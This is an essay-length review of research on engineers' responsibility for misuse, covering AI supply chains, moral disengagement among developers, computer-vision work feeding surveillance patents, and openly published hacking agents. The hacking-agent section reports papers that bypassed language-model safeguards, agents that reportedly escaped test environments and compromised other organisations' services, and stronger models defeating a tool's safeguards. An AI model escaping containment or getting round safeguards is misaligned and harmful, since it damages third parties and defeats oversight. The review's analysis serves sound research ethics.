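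Under this approach, the maintainer of the person-detecting library would have to say what data the model was trained on and where it fails, and take notice when a user asks a worrying question. The maintainer would not have to imagine every building where someone might install the library. The integrator would have to ask the plant what the system was for and report any problems to the maintainer.

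Widder and Nafus describe three ways to put this into practice. The most cautious keeps the modules as they are. Each model would come with a model card, a document describing the model's purpose and limits, and each engineer would add what they knew. Managers would decide which questions belong to engineers and which to sales, legal or design staff. Companies could adopt this easily, but the people a system might harm would still have no part in it.

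A more ambitious approach would strengthen the connections between companies. Customers would ask suppliers harder questions, contracts would include obligations, and engineers would hear about real incidents. Engineers would also ask what their design makes easier or harder, rather than whether they have full control. The team that removed the facial-recognition tools was already asking that first question.

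The most radical proposal is to give up modularity and build each system with the people it will affect. The anthropologist Mary Gray and her colleagues met weekly for 19 months, and biweekly for six more, with community health-care workers in North Carolina to create a software-based patient intake form. Developers who work this closely with people have a good chance of noticing harm early. But it is hard to see how anyone could write a compiler or an operating system this way.

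Stronger connections seem the most promising of these proposals against misuse, because they require neither complete knowledge nor complete control. But a supplier who asks awkward questions may lose the customer, and one participant opposed ethical discussions of every use case for this reason. Widder and Nafus did not test any of the proposals, so how much misuse the proposals would prevent is unknown.

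### What moral engagement included

Developers were passing responsibility to users before today's AI products existed. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies. All six said that ethics was useful to their organisation but that their development practices did not take it into account. Most had taken some steps to prevent harm, but they left the main responsibility to users, who were expected to judge the system's suggestions critically. Yet they also thought users would gain nothing from technical explanations. One said that workers at a paper plant did not know what happened inside the system and did not need to. Developers can't reasonably rely on users to catch errors while telling them so little about how the system works.

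*Not in my AI* (Nichol, Halley and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews conducted in 2019 and 2020 with 40 people in the United States who developed machine-learning tools that make predictions for health care. The interviewers did not ask directly about responsibility for harm, but many participants brought it up. Of all participants, 70% said something that the researchers classed as morally engaged.

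This figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the engaged statements showed only that the speaker was aware of a moral issue. Speakers less often accepted responsibility, connected the issue with their own values, addressed a conflict of interest or identified something they could do. Few developers described doing anything to prevent harm. A developer could therefore count as engaged after remarking that a false prediction might hurt a patient, even if the remark led to no change in the product.

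Some participants did go further. One described a program that decides insurance claims using a threshold the developer must choose. With a stricter threshold, the program denies more valid claims but pays fewer invalid ones. The participant preferred to err on the side of paying, and said the data scientist had "tremendous powers" because the other people involved did not really understand the choice. Another participant had helped steer a separate team away from predicting costs, which could lead to irrelevant or harmful predictions about patients.

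Other developers played down the risks or their own role. Nichol and colleagues identified eight kinds of such statements. Some developers said that current medical practice was worse, that a clinician made the final decision, that harm came from using the product in unintended ways, or that regulation would prevent it. The researchers called these statements moral disengagement but did not claim to know what the speakers were thinking. Some of the statements may be sound. Pointing to the clinician, for example, is reasonable if the clinician has the time and information to overrule the tool, but not if the hospital bought the tool to save the clinician's time.

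Almost no one made both engaged and disengaged statements. Nichol and colleagues could not say whether education, clinical experience, seniority or something else explained which kind a person made. Fantus, Li and colleagues wrote in *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (January 2026) that far less was known about how medical AI developers deal with ethical challenges than about the views of clinicians and patients.

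### Concern without power

A developer who recognises a harm and does nothing may not care, or may be unable to prevent it. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied software engineers who plainly did care. They asked engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were supposed to work on, received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. People with such concerns had the most reason to respond, so the study can't establish how common the concerns are, but it is more informative about what happened after engineers had them.

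How employers responded to a concern depended largely on how much it threatened their plans. Everyone at one company was already worried about crane accidents, so when an engineer found a problem in software that simulated construction cranes, the company investigated at once and traced the problem to a data-entry error.

Another employer asked the same engineer to round off property coordinates in a system that checked whether properties qualified for insurance. The rounding would have wrongly denied cover to some people. The engineer, who had once lost belongings in a flood, suggested having the program return "maybe" for properties near a boundary so that someone would check them. The client said she didn't care. The engineer's manager threatened to fire the engineer, who then quit.

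Concerns about a company's whole business were even harder to raise. An engineer at a payday lender thought that doing so would amount to asking the founders to shut the company down, and expected them to answer, "Alright, leave, I guess."

Some engineers did get results. One worried that a facial-identification project would lead to surveillance, and persuaded management to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. The engineer did this by arguing that the team had too few people for the harder project. Another refused to release a rushed update to hospital software and told the manager to fire them or write them up, and management then reconsidered. Others quietly worked slowly or badly. When engineers resigned, some companies hired a replacement, but one client cancelled the project.

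Money and immigration status affected what engineers dared to do. Those with savings or no dependants found it easier to refuse work. In the United States, someone on an employer-sponsored visa may have to find a new job quickly or leave the country after losing their job. One engineer was so distressed by an assignment that they vomited in the car park before work. Someone who saw only the finished product could not have known whether the engineers who built it were distressed or felt nothing.

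Company ethics programmes can help an engineer put a concern into words, but they do not necessarily solve this problem, because someone still has to pay for the fix. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) point to research suggesting that responsible-AI standards may also limit which concerns workers can legitimately raise.

A larger survey suggests that many developers would comply. Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024 for *A New Digital Divide?* (2025). More than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. Miklian and Hoelscher also asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could help someone surveil citizens. In response, 74% said they would still build it, and the other 26% said they would refuse or take the matter to someone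 higher up. The sample was not random, and people may behave differently when a real manager asks.

Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that those who would comply might fear for their jobs, feel a sense of duty or believe that someone else would do it anyway. The 74% figure doesn't distinguish between these reasons and indifference, or between the reasons themselves. However, more than half of the developers at social media companies said they would build the feature "without significant objection". Fear alone doesn't explain that answer well, since a frightened employee could still object in an anonymous survey.

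Having a lot to lose is also different from having no choice. In IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), the software founder Andrew Duca says that developers now worry more about finding another job, but also that if you earn seven figures, you will "turn your head to a lot of things". An engineer who risks deportation has a much better excuse than one who risks a very large salary. Engineers may find it hard to tell the difference in their own case. An interviewee in *It's about power* said that people with families or medical conditions can talk themselves into believing they have no choice.

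### When dividing the work is fair

No engineer can investigate everything. Widder and Nafus accept that having everyone do everything would be poor project management, and Vakkuri and colleagues think it unfair to expect developers to carry out a full ethical analysis without training or help. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) offers a more positive defence of limited responsibility, arguing that engineers should focus on the ethical questions they can influence, because managers and earlier decisions have usually settled much of a product before they start work. The number of such questions depends on the assignment. A team asked to keep birds off a property can compare several methods and choose a humane one, while an engineer given detailed specifications for one device has less to decide.

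*With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2025) goes further, calling for software engineers to become stewards of their profession "beyond commercial practice". The ideal is attractive, but some engineers have lost their jobs or their health over concerns their employers didn't share.

Division of labour can fairly excuse an engineer from dealing with misuse if a colleague has accepted that task, knows what the engineer knows and can change the product. Hospitals and building sites depend on such arrangements. The translation engineer, however, only assumed that some later engineer would deal with bias. If everyone in a chain assumes this, nobody does the work, even though each person has a plausible reason for leaving it to someone else.

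People also sometimes want the excuse to cover more than it does. An engineer who has properly left the review of customers to a legal team does not have to repeat the review. But if the engineer happens to see that a customer is using the product to stalk someone, the legal team's responsibility for customers does not excuse staying silent, since telling the legal team takes five minutes.

### Who can trace and correct the harm

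AI products now often combine models, data and services from several companies, which makes it harder to hand over responsibility properly. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) describe a "nobody's fault" environment in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. The company that sells a product blames the model it bought, the model's provider blames how the company used it, and either may be right. A provider can update a model and introduce errors into a customer's product without the customer knowing about the change or being able to reverse it. Large providers can also impose contracts that disclaim responsibility, leaving smaller customers to answer for faults they did not cause.

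*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an imagined mental-health chatbot for a company's employees. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a therapeutic reply. The system ends up treating a passing remark as a high-priority case with a formal report. Each component may have done roughly what its developer intended, so testing the language model alone would not reveal the problem.

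Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. In the chatbot example, different people could contribute to these responses. The developer who connected the components could record what passed between them, find out where the remark came to be treated as a crisis, and stop the automatic reports the same day. The provider of the classification service could change what counts as a crisis, but might not know how customers use the result. The employer could withdraw the report and compensate the employee. The developer of the open-weight model could improve the next version but not change the copy already running.

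If a manager misuses the chatbot to find out which employees are likely to take sick leave, the developer who connected the components is again best placed to trace what happened, because each of the other suppliers sees only part of it. But if managers at twenty firms try the same thing, a company that hosts the model for all of them could notice a pattern that no single customer could.

Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to examine how components affect one another, as well as test models separately. This would require records from several companies, some of which have commercial or legal reasons not to share them. Hopkins and colleagues found no standard way to audit or trace a harm across an AI supply chain.

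## Computer-vision research and the language that hides surveillance

Patent applicants often cite the research papers they draw on, which makes it possible to trace some research part of the way to a product. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) did this for computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. Many people see research in this field as neutral and remote from any application. Kalluri and colleagues examined how much of it had fed into surveillance technology, and how researchers and patent applicants wrote about the people in the pictures. *Nature* published the study in 2025.

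### What the team read and what it counted

The collection consists of more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the most influential in the field, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The papers date from 1990 to 2020. The team read a small part of this collection by hand and searched the rest automatically.

For the manual analysis, the team randomly drew 100 papers and 100 patents from 2010 to 2020, pairing each paper with a patent that cites it. Six researchers, some of them computer-vision experts, read the documents line by line, looked at the figures, and recorded the most specific kind of human data that each technology extracts.

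| Most specific kind of data | Papers (of 100) | Patents (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces or eyes | 35 | 27 |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36 | 38 |
| Places that people use, such as homes, offices and streets | 18 | 16 |
| Other data about people, such as preferences or location | 1 | 5 |
| Unspecified "objects", "images" or the like | 9 | 13 |
| Only non-human things | 1 | 1 |

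The first four rows add up to the study's best-known result, that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extract data about humans. The row for places is the most debatable. For example, one paper in that row divides scenes into objects and illustrates the method with a picture of an office. Without that row, the totals would be 72% and 70%.

The 90% and 86% describe the hand-read sample, as a 2025 press release from Nature Asia makes clear. ScienceBlog's *Computer Vision Research Fuels Mass Surveillance Machine* wrongly applied them to computer-vision papers and patents in general. It also wrongly reported them as the shares that extract data about human bodies, when only 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents in the sample dealt with bodies or body parts. A patent had cited every paper in the sample, so the sample may not represent computer-vision papers that no patent has cited.

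For the automatic part, the team compiled a list of words that suggest surveillance, such as "surveillance", "pedestrian", "military", "office" and "hand". They counted any patent containing at least one of these words as a surveillance patent, which gave them more than 11,000. Of the 1990s papers cited by any patent, 50% were cited by at least one surveillance patent, compared with 79% for the 2010s. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the two decades.

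Much of that rise reflects the growth of patenting in general. Patents cite 664 of the papers from the 1990s and 2,327 of those from the 2010s, about three and a half times as many. Even if the share linked to surveillance had stayed at 50%, the number of linked papers would have grown to about three and a half times its size, and the rest of the rise comes from the increase in that share.

Using a different method, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) reached a much smaller figure. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, they estimated that 5.5% of about 260,000 computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019 dealt with surveillance. They used a language model to identify the tasks named in titles and abstracts, and counted six as surveillance, including face recognition, crowd counting and recognising the same person in different places. They left out object detection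 because it serves many purposes, and they call their estimate conservative.

The two results are compatible because Acharya and colleagues counted research aimed at particular surveillance tasks, while Kalluri and colleagues counted research that later appeared in patents mentioning people or the places they use. General methods, which can help a camera find a suspect or a stray dog, account for most of the disagreement.

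### People called objects

While reading the 200 documents, the team noted and discussed examples of language that concealed surveillance or avoided mentioning it. In some documents, "object" included people. One paper on how people handle things used the word for "both interactional objects and human body parts". Another described a surveillance system that watches people, animals and vehicles, and called each of them a "moving object".

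Other documents did not mention people in their text. One paper described its task only as classifying objects, but tiny lettering in its first figure shows that the classes include "person", "people" and "person sitting".

Kalluri and colleagues did not report how common either practice was. Trinity College Dublin, where co-author Abeba Birhane works, nevertheless announced that surveillance has been "increasingly hidden by jargon". The examples cannot establish a trend, because all the papers the team read by hand date from 2010 or later. In the team's comparison of paper titles, "shape" and "edge" were typical of the 1990s and "person" and "action" of the 2010s, so titles have, if anything, become more open about people.

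Still, the examples look like what Bandura calls euphemism. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (2002), he explains that mild language makes harmful conduct respectable and reduces people's sense of responsibility for it. An army may call the civilians it kills "collateral damage". People can also leave out who did something, or borrow the vocabulary of a legitimate activity, as members of the Nixon administration did by calling a criminal conspiracy a "game plan". Bandura cites a 1975 experiment by Diener and colleagues in which people behaved much more cruelly when an assault had a harmless-sounding name than when it was called aggression.

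Euphemism in this sense must both hide a harm and make it easier for the speaker to take part in it. The examples mainly concern the first. Co-author Myra Cheng addressed the second in an interview for 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, saying that calling people objects makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for them. She may be right, but the team studied documents and did not ask researchers how they felt about their work. An experiment like Diener's could test her claim, for example by asking some engineers to build an "object tracker" and others a "person tracker", then comparing how many in each group ask what the program is for.

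Researchers also have an innocent reason to say "object": the same program can draw boxes around people, dogs and buses, and they need one word for all of them. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) use "objectness" in *YOLOv3* for a program's estimate of whether a box contains anything it should detect, and they mention "Woman" and "Person" as labels that can apply to the same box. They end the paper by warning about killing and the sale of personal data, so they were evidently still thinking about the people in the pictures when they used this vocabulary.

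Lead author Pratyusha Ria Kalluri told 404 Media that using "object" to mean a human was not always the default. Patent lawyers had told the team that people made a concerted effort to establish the convention in law. Patent lawyers have a commercial reason to prefer broad words, since a patent on detecting objects covers more products than a patent on detecting people.

The wording can mislead readers whatever the motive. A journalist or ethics reviewer who searches for "person" will miss a paper that mentions people only in the text inside a figure. The charge of obscuring surveillance is weaker against the paper about the "moving object", because it had just explained that the term included people and that the system was for surveillance.

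### From a patent to a camera

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it doesn't show that anyone built the invention or used it on people. The word list adds some uncertainty, because "hand" also occurs in "on the other hand". Kalluri and colleagues checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often refers to computer memory. They think their counts are probably too low, since for a few patents they could search only the abstract. They probably missed some patents for this reason, but that doesn't remove the ones the list caught by mistake.

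The definition of surveillance is also broad. It covers gathering or attending to any data that someone could connect to other people, so it can include a self-driving car that detects pedestrians to avoid hitting them. Co-author Luca Soldaini defended this to 404 Media, saying that such a car records people without their consent and that police have requested the footage as evidence.

Soldaini is right that a safety system can become a surveillance system, but only if someone decides to keep the footage. A car, for example, can brake for a pedestrian and then delete the image. The team looked for technologies that guaranteed people control over data about themselves and found none in the 200 documents. However, the papers rarely discussed storage, so the lack of a guarantee does not show that the researchers wanted anyone to keep the data.

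Kalluri and colleagues also argue, drawing on earlier work on surveillance, that the mere possibility of being watched makes people fearful and leads them to censor themselves. This is a good reason to care about what a technology can do as well as what people have done with it. The argument applies better to cameras that people know about than to an unused patent.

The study's most persuasive reply concerns foresight. Researchers and patent applicants had themselves stated or shown the uses recorded in its hand-read sample. One patent proposes automated patrols of the United States' borders with Canada and Mexico. People who describe such a use cannot later claim that it surprised them. The reply is weaker against researchers who develop general methods, since they may have had no particular use in mind, but they have had less excuse for not considering surveillance since the study appeared.

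### Redmon's withdrawal

Joseph Redmon, the first author of the YOLOv3 paper, eventually left the field over such uses. He had introduced YOLO ("You Only Look Once") in 2016 as a graduate student at the University of Washington. YOLO finds and labels the objects in a picture in a single step, which made it fast enough for live video.

Redmon was already worried by the third version, in 2018, although he and Farhadi still put the code online. In the paper, they joked that the technology was in good hands at Google and Facebook, and that the military had never done anything horrible with new technology. They disclosed in a footnote that Redmon's funding came from the Office of Naval Research and Google. They hoped that most people were using computer vision for harmless things such as counting zebras, but wrote that researchers must "at least consider the harm our work might be doing" and look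 for ways to reduce it.

In February 2020, NeurIPS, a major AI conference, began asking authors to describe the social consequences of their work. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) recounts the argument that followed on Twitter. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that someone should decide not to submit because of its social consequences. Redmon replied that he had stopped computer-vision research because the military applications and privacy concerns had become "impossible to ignore".

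Grosse thought predicting social effects was difficult and should be left to specialists. Redmon called this "a really bad argument". Grosse's view is another appeal to the division of labour, and it depends on specialists actually making those predictions.

Kevin Zakka, then a master's student at Stanford, objected that Redmon could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness. Redmon had already tried this with a warning in the YOLOv3 paper. According to *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), that version was still the most popular of the series six years later. Many users may therefore have seen the warning, but it did not make the program unpopular. Zakka still had a point, since a respected researcher can also teach students, review papers and push conferences to change their rules.

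Other developers released YOLOv4 two months after Redmon's announcement, "to the relief of many" in the field, according to Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020). When asked about the new version, Redmon answered "doesn't matter what I think!", according to the newsletter Import AI (2020). Different developers released another version in June. The series had reached YOLOv10 by 2024, and the company Ultralytics invited people to see new YOLO models at an event in Shenzhen in September 2026, according to Pourdad's *Ultralytics YOLO Vision 2026*. BestHub reports that the original YOLO paper won a prize for lasting influence at CVPR in 2026.

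Redmon's departure did not stop YOLO. It may have slowed the work or changed its direction, but nobody knows what he would have produced if he had stayed. YOLOv4 was finished so soon after his announcement that work on it had probably already started, and his published methods and code made his help unnecessary. Refusing to publish the first version might have made more difference. Redmon still shares responsibility for the versions he worked on before leaving in 2020.

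Redmon did not think one person's refusal would be enough, but he argued that facial recognition would not be developed if enough researchers considered its risks. In the Trinity College Dublin announcement, Birhane likewise suggests that researchers refuse on grounds of conscience, protest together and cancel surveillance projects. One researcher's departure could encourage others, but there is no count of how many followed Redmon.

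The clearest change was in Redmon's own work. He returned to vision research at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, where he was a lead author on *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). OlmoEarth is a family of models that analyse satellite images, for example to map mangrove forests and crops. In *The Real AI Alignment Problem* (2026), Redmon links this environmental work to a talk he gave at a workshop on AI for peace.

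OlmoEarth is also a dual-use tool. Its developers tested it on detecting ships, which interests navies as well as conservationists. Herzog and colleagues therefore chose a licence that restricts military, defence and extractive-industry uses but still lets people download the models. Redmon said in The AI Economy's *Ai2 Launches OlmoEarth, an Open AI Platform for Earth Monitoring* that partner organisations could keep using everything even if Ai2 disappeared, and so could a navy that ignored the licence.

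## Hacking agents published to help defenders

Researchers who build hacking agents can't say, as computer-vision researchers often can, that they had no harmful use in mind, because these programs are designed to break into computers. They usually defend their work by saying that it should help companies, hospitals and public bodies find their weak points before criminals do.

A penetration test is a break-in that the owner of a computer system has agreed to. The tester looks for weaknesses, tries to exploit them, and reports which attempts worked so that the owner can fix the weaknesses. An autonomous penetration-testing agent does much of this work without a human tester. A language model selects each step, and the software around it, called a harness, carries out the step and returns the results to the model. The agent works just as well on a system whose owner has not agreed to a test.

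Happe and colleagues argue that these agents differ from the attack tools that security researchers have shared for decades. An older tool takes training to use and does roughly the same thing every time, within limits its operator sets. An agent's behaviour is hard to predict, nobody can list its possible effects in advance, and a beginner can run it. That beginner may be a criminal, or the only IT technician at a small charity that can't afford a professional security test. ISC2, an association of security professionals, estimates that the world is short of 4.7 million cybersecurity experts.

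### What 54 papers reported

Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien, who build hacking agents themselves, have examined how researchers write about the risks. In *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (2025), they looked at 15 prototypes and found that the researchers had mentioned ethics for 13 of them. In 2026 they published a larger version of this audit, covering 54 papers from 2023 to 2026.

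They found 35 of the papers by searching Scopus, a database of published research. They found the other 19, all preprints missing from Scopus, by searching work that cited two early papers on hacking agents. For each paper, they recorded the coverage of eleven matters as explicit, partial, absent or not applicable.

| What Happe and Cito looked for | What the researchers reported (number of papers) |
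|---|---|
| Discussion of ethics | A titled section (20) or a discussion elsewhere (17) |
| People affected | At least two groups and the benefits to them (30) |
| Harms and benefits | Both (24); a weighing of the two and an explicit decision to go ahead (4) |
| Dual use | Potential for misuse (31) |
| Future models | A warning that better models would make the tool more dangerous (2) |
| Laboratory safety | Measures to contain the agent during tests (49) |
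| Ethics board | No review in nine papers where one might have applied |
| New vulnerabilities | Disclosure to the vendors, in the only paper that found any |
| Safeguards of the language model | Bypasses (9), none of which the researchers reported to the model's provider |
| Release | Public code or full prompts (27) |
| Help for defenders | Concrete advice (4); general advice or none in the rest |

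Researchers acknowledged dual use in 31 papers (57%), but reported a concrete countermeasure against misuse in only 8 (15%). In four of those eight, they restricted access to their code for security reasons, and in the other four they gave defenders concrete advice. Of the 31 papers that acknowledge dual use, 24 contain no concrete countermeasure, and 15 of those also lack general advice, such as removing unneeded software.

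By contrast, researchers described precautions for their own laboratory in 91% of the papers. Happe and Cito conclude that safeguards commonly protect the experiment rather than the public. This is slightly unfair, because containing an agent also protects outsiders from accidents. In incidents made public in July 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' services. But containment in the laboratory doesn't prevent a stranger from downloading the agent and using it to attack a hospital.

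Happe and Cito also calculated the most generous figures they could. They assumed that everyone who kept code private did so to prevent abuse and that anyone who protected a laboratory understood the danger of misuse, and they counted general advice as a countermeasure. On those assumptions, researchers recognised the danger in 52 papers and acted on it in 38. The gap becomes much smaller, but the assumptions are hard to believe. Researchers gave security as the reason in only four of the 27 papers where they withheld both code and prompts.

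Surprisingly, researchers who released code or prompts acknowledged dual use more often (19 of 27 papers, or 70%) than those who released neither (12 of 27, or 44%). With so few papers, the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, a likely explanation is that people who publish an attack tool expect questions about misuse that those who keep one private may never have to consider. Private code is therefore poor evidence that a developer is cautious, as commercial plans or untidy code may also be the reason for withholding it.

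The audit covers only what researchers wrote. Someone may have warned a model's provider, or rejected a more dangerous design, without mentioning it in the paper. One author did most of the coding, although two language models also coded papers as a check and the authors reviewed the disagreements. Five of the 54 papers are by the auditors. Without those, the share that acknowledges dual use would be between 53% and 63%, depending on how many of the five acknowledge it, so this conflict of interest can't have produced the main result.

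### When helping defenders justifies a release

Bandura lists appealing to a worthy purpose among the ways people excuse harm, but such a purpose can also be a good reason to act. AI has helped defenders a great deal. Happe and colleagues report that Mozilla made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. One release contained 271 fixes made with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. However, Anthropic had restricted who could use that model, so Mozilla's success is evidence that defenders benefit from strong tools, but not that those tools have to be available to everyone.

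Restrictions can also hinder defenders, who can't wait for a provider to approve an application in the middle of an attack. After an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff wanted to investigate with an Anthropic model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work and they had to use an open-weight model.

Researchers disagree about which of these considerations should decide a release. Happe and Cito quote Fang and colleagues, who built an agent that attacks websites and withheld the detailed steps because they thought the risks of publishing them outweighed the benefits. Happe and Cito also quote Zhang and colleagues, who built the CyBench hacking tests and released their code so that others could check and extend the work. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument that restrictions hurt defenders more than criminals, who can buy equivalent tools on the black market. This is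 another form of the inevitability claim, which is weaker for beginners because they may not know where to buy such tools or how to use them.

A good purpose also has to justify the specific thing released. Suppose a paper shows that an agent can break into a typical office network for the price of a restaurant meal. Security managers need to know this, but they can learn it from the paper without having the agent. Publishing the agent needs a further reason, for example that small organisations will run it on their own networks and can fix what it finds. If they have nobody to make the repairs, they will only learn about weaknesses that an attacker could use the same agent to exploit.

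Another reason to publish code is that other scientists can't easily check a result without it. But researchers can meet part of this need by sharing code privately. USENIX, which runs one of the four leading security conferences, asks authors in its call for papers for 2027 to show reviewers their code where possible, even if they can't make it public.

The most common justification in the 2025 version of the audit, given for 60% of the prototypes, was that defenders must prepare. It would be more convincing if researchers more often told defenders how to prepare. In the larger audit, they gave concrete advice in only four of 54 papers. Most of the agents automate attacks that security experts already know, so the researchers could have described ways to detect or stop those attacks. They may see the tool itself as the help, but then they should explain who will use it and how those people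 will get it before attackers do.

Automation could relieve the shortage of testers for a few years but then make it worse, which is another problem with using the shortage to justify hacking agents. Beginners in cybersecurity learn by doing simple tasks, such as running basic scans and reading logs. Happe and colleagues fear that if agents take over these tasks, fewer people will become experts who can step in when an agent fails.

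Happe and Cito have become more cautious. In 2025 they favoured releasing agents in much the same way as older security tools, and suggested putting a human in charge of dangerous steps rather than keeping the tools secret. A year later, writing with Jasmin Wachter, they pointed out that human approval prevents accidents but not attacks, because an attacker can approve everything. They now recommend that researchers put attack components behind structured access, meaning a controlled service that checks its users.

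### The same tool with a stronger model

An agent can become more dangerous after its developer has finished it. Happe and colleagues imagine a developer who gives an agent the best available safeguards, so that it attacks only the systems its operator has permission to test. Later, the operator swaps in a stronger language model, or the model's provider upgrades the old one. Although the tool itself hasn't changed, the new model can get past the safeguards and do things the developer never intended. Happe and colleagues assume that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the new ability or how it would defeat the safeguards.

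They conclude that the tool-maker still helped cause any resulting harm but deserves less blame for it. Blaming the tool-maker fully would mean judging an old decision by knowledge nobody had at the time. This seems right, and it fits the principle that responsibility depends partly on what a developer could foresee.

But the conclusion depends on the assumption about foresight, which few people publishing an agent in 2026 could honestly make. Cochise, an agent that Happe and Cito built, improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with newer models. With that improvement, an agent that had succeeded in 2 of 100 attempts would succeed in 32 to 50, with no change to its code. Tool-makers can predict that users will replace the model with a better one, since many harnesses let them, even if they can't predict how a future model will get around a particular safeguard. Yet researchers warned in only two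 of the 54 papers that better models would make their tool more dangerous.

The thought experiment therefore excuses someone who published in 2023, when most models were poor at hacking, more than someone who publishes now. It also concerns an operator who means well. A malicious operator can remove safeguards from public code, so they offer little protection, and a tool-maker can know this without foreseeing any new technology. Happe and Cito make the modest request that ethics statements explain how better models would change the risks, which would make it harder for researchers to say later that the danger surprised them.

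As models improve, it also becomes harder to argue that a prototype is too weak to matter. Researchers made this argument for three of the 15 prototypes in the 2025 audit, and it was sometimes doubtful even then. Singer and colleagues wrote in their ethics section that their agent's small number of capabilities limited the harm it could do in practice, but they also reported that it fully succeeded in 5 of 10 simulated networks and at least partly in 9.

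By April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Recent research also indicates that small models, which people can run on their own computers, can achieve competitive results. The first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model came in July, the same month as the attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

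In the autumn, attackers reportedly used ARTEX, a penetration-testing agent that anyone can download, against South Korean financial firms (Park, 2026, *누구나 내려받는 '침투테스트 AI'…악용 땐 공격무기 돌변*). In November, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) described widely available AI tools that help attackers breach company networks within hours. *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that an internet search had found about 4,200 exposed copies of AI hacking tools. Some of those copies may belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers.

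Attackers' abuse of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI shows that an openly published agent can do real damage with the models of 2026. A researcher who now calls a prototype harmless should therefore have tested it with a current model. Neither tool is among the 54 audited prototypes, so the incidents don't show that academic papers supplied these attackers.

Withdrawing a tool after its release has limited effect. The Hacker News reports in *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) that the security company ThreatBook discontinued the tool's open-source version in November 2026, but independent copies remain available. ThreatBook can at least stop improving the public version, which matters because the tool needs regular updates.

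### Do required ethics statements help?

Conferences can make researchers write about misuse, and they have tried this before. The 2020 NeurIPS rule that Redmon and Grosse argued over required a statement covering both good and bad effects. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted that year. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The conference allowed researchers to opt out, and they effectively did so for 10% of the papers, for example by writing "Not applicable". In the most theoretical fields, the share was about a quarter.

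Authors also used more words for good effects than for bad ones. Ashurst and colleagues admit that word count is a crude measure, but their result is consistent with Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos's closer reading of 300 statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Some researchers in that sample left out negative effects or mentioned them only briefly. In a survey for Abuhamad and Rheault's *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), most respondents had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

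The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse in detail. Some members of that team contributed to the paper mainly by analysing such problems. Statements are evidently better when writing them is somebody's job than when they are written in the hour before the deadline. None of these studies can show whether the rule led anyone to change a project, because they examined statements and attitudes and had no comparison group. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate section with a checklist, which included a question about whether authors had discussed possible negative effects.

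*[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research (2025)* found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%) of 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences. USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory in 2025. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Dralle and Mrowczynski, 2026) reports that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because they lacked this section.

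Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, half of them senior. More than half of the 20 said that ethics sections helped them reflect, and one had "thought more about ethics" for USENIX than for any other conference. But two junior researchers described copying phrases from other papers or having a language model write the section. One conference chair said that almost everyone they had talked to hated the rule. An interviewee had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it, so authors who fail one ethics review can sometimes try elsewhere.

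Only 37% of the 54 papers on hacking agents have the titled ethics section that two of the leading conferences required in their 2026 rules, so most would have failed those rules. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will get authors to prevent misuse as well as recognise it, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing who might suffer. They want conferences to ask instead which concrete steps prevent the harm and how much harm the authors accept.

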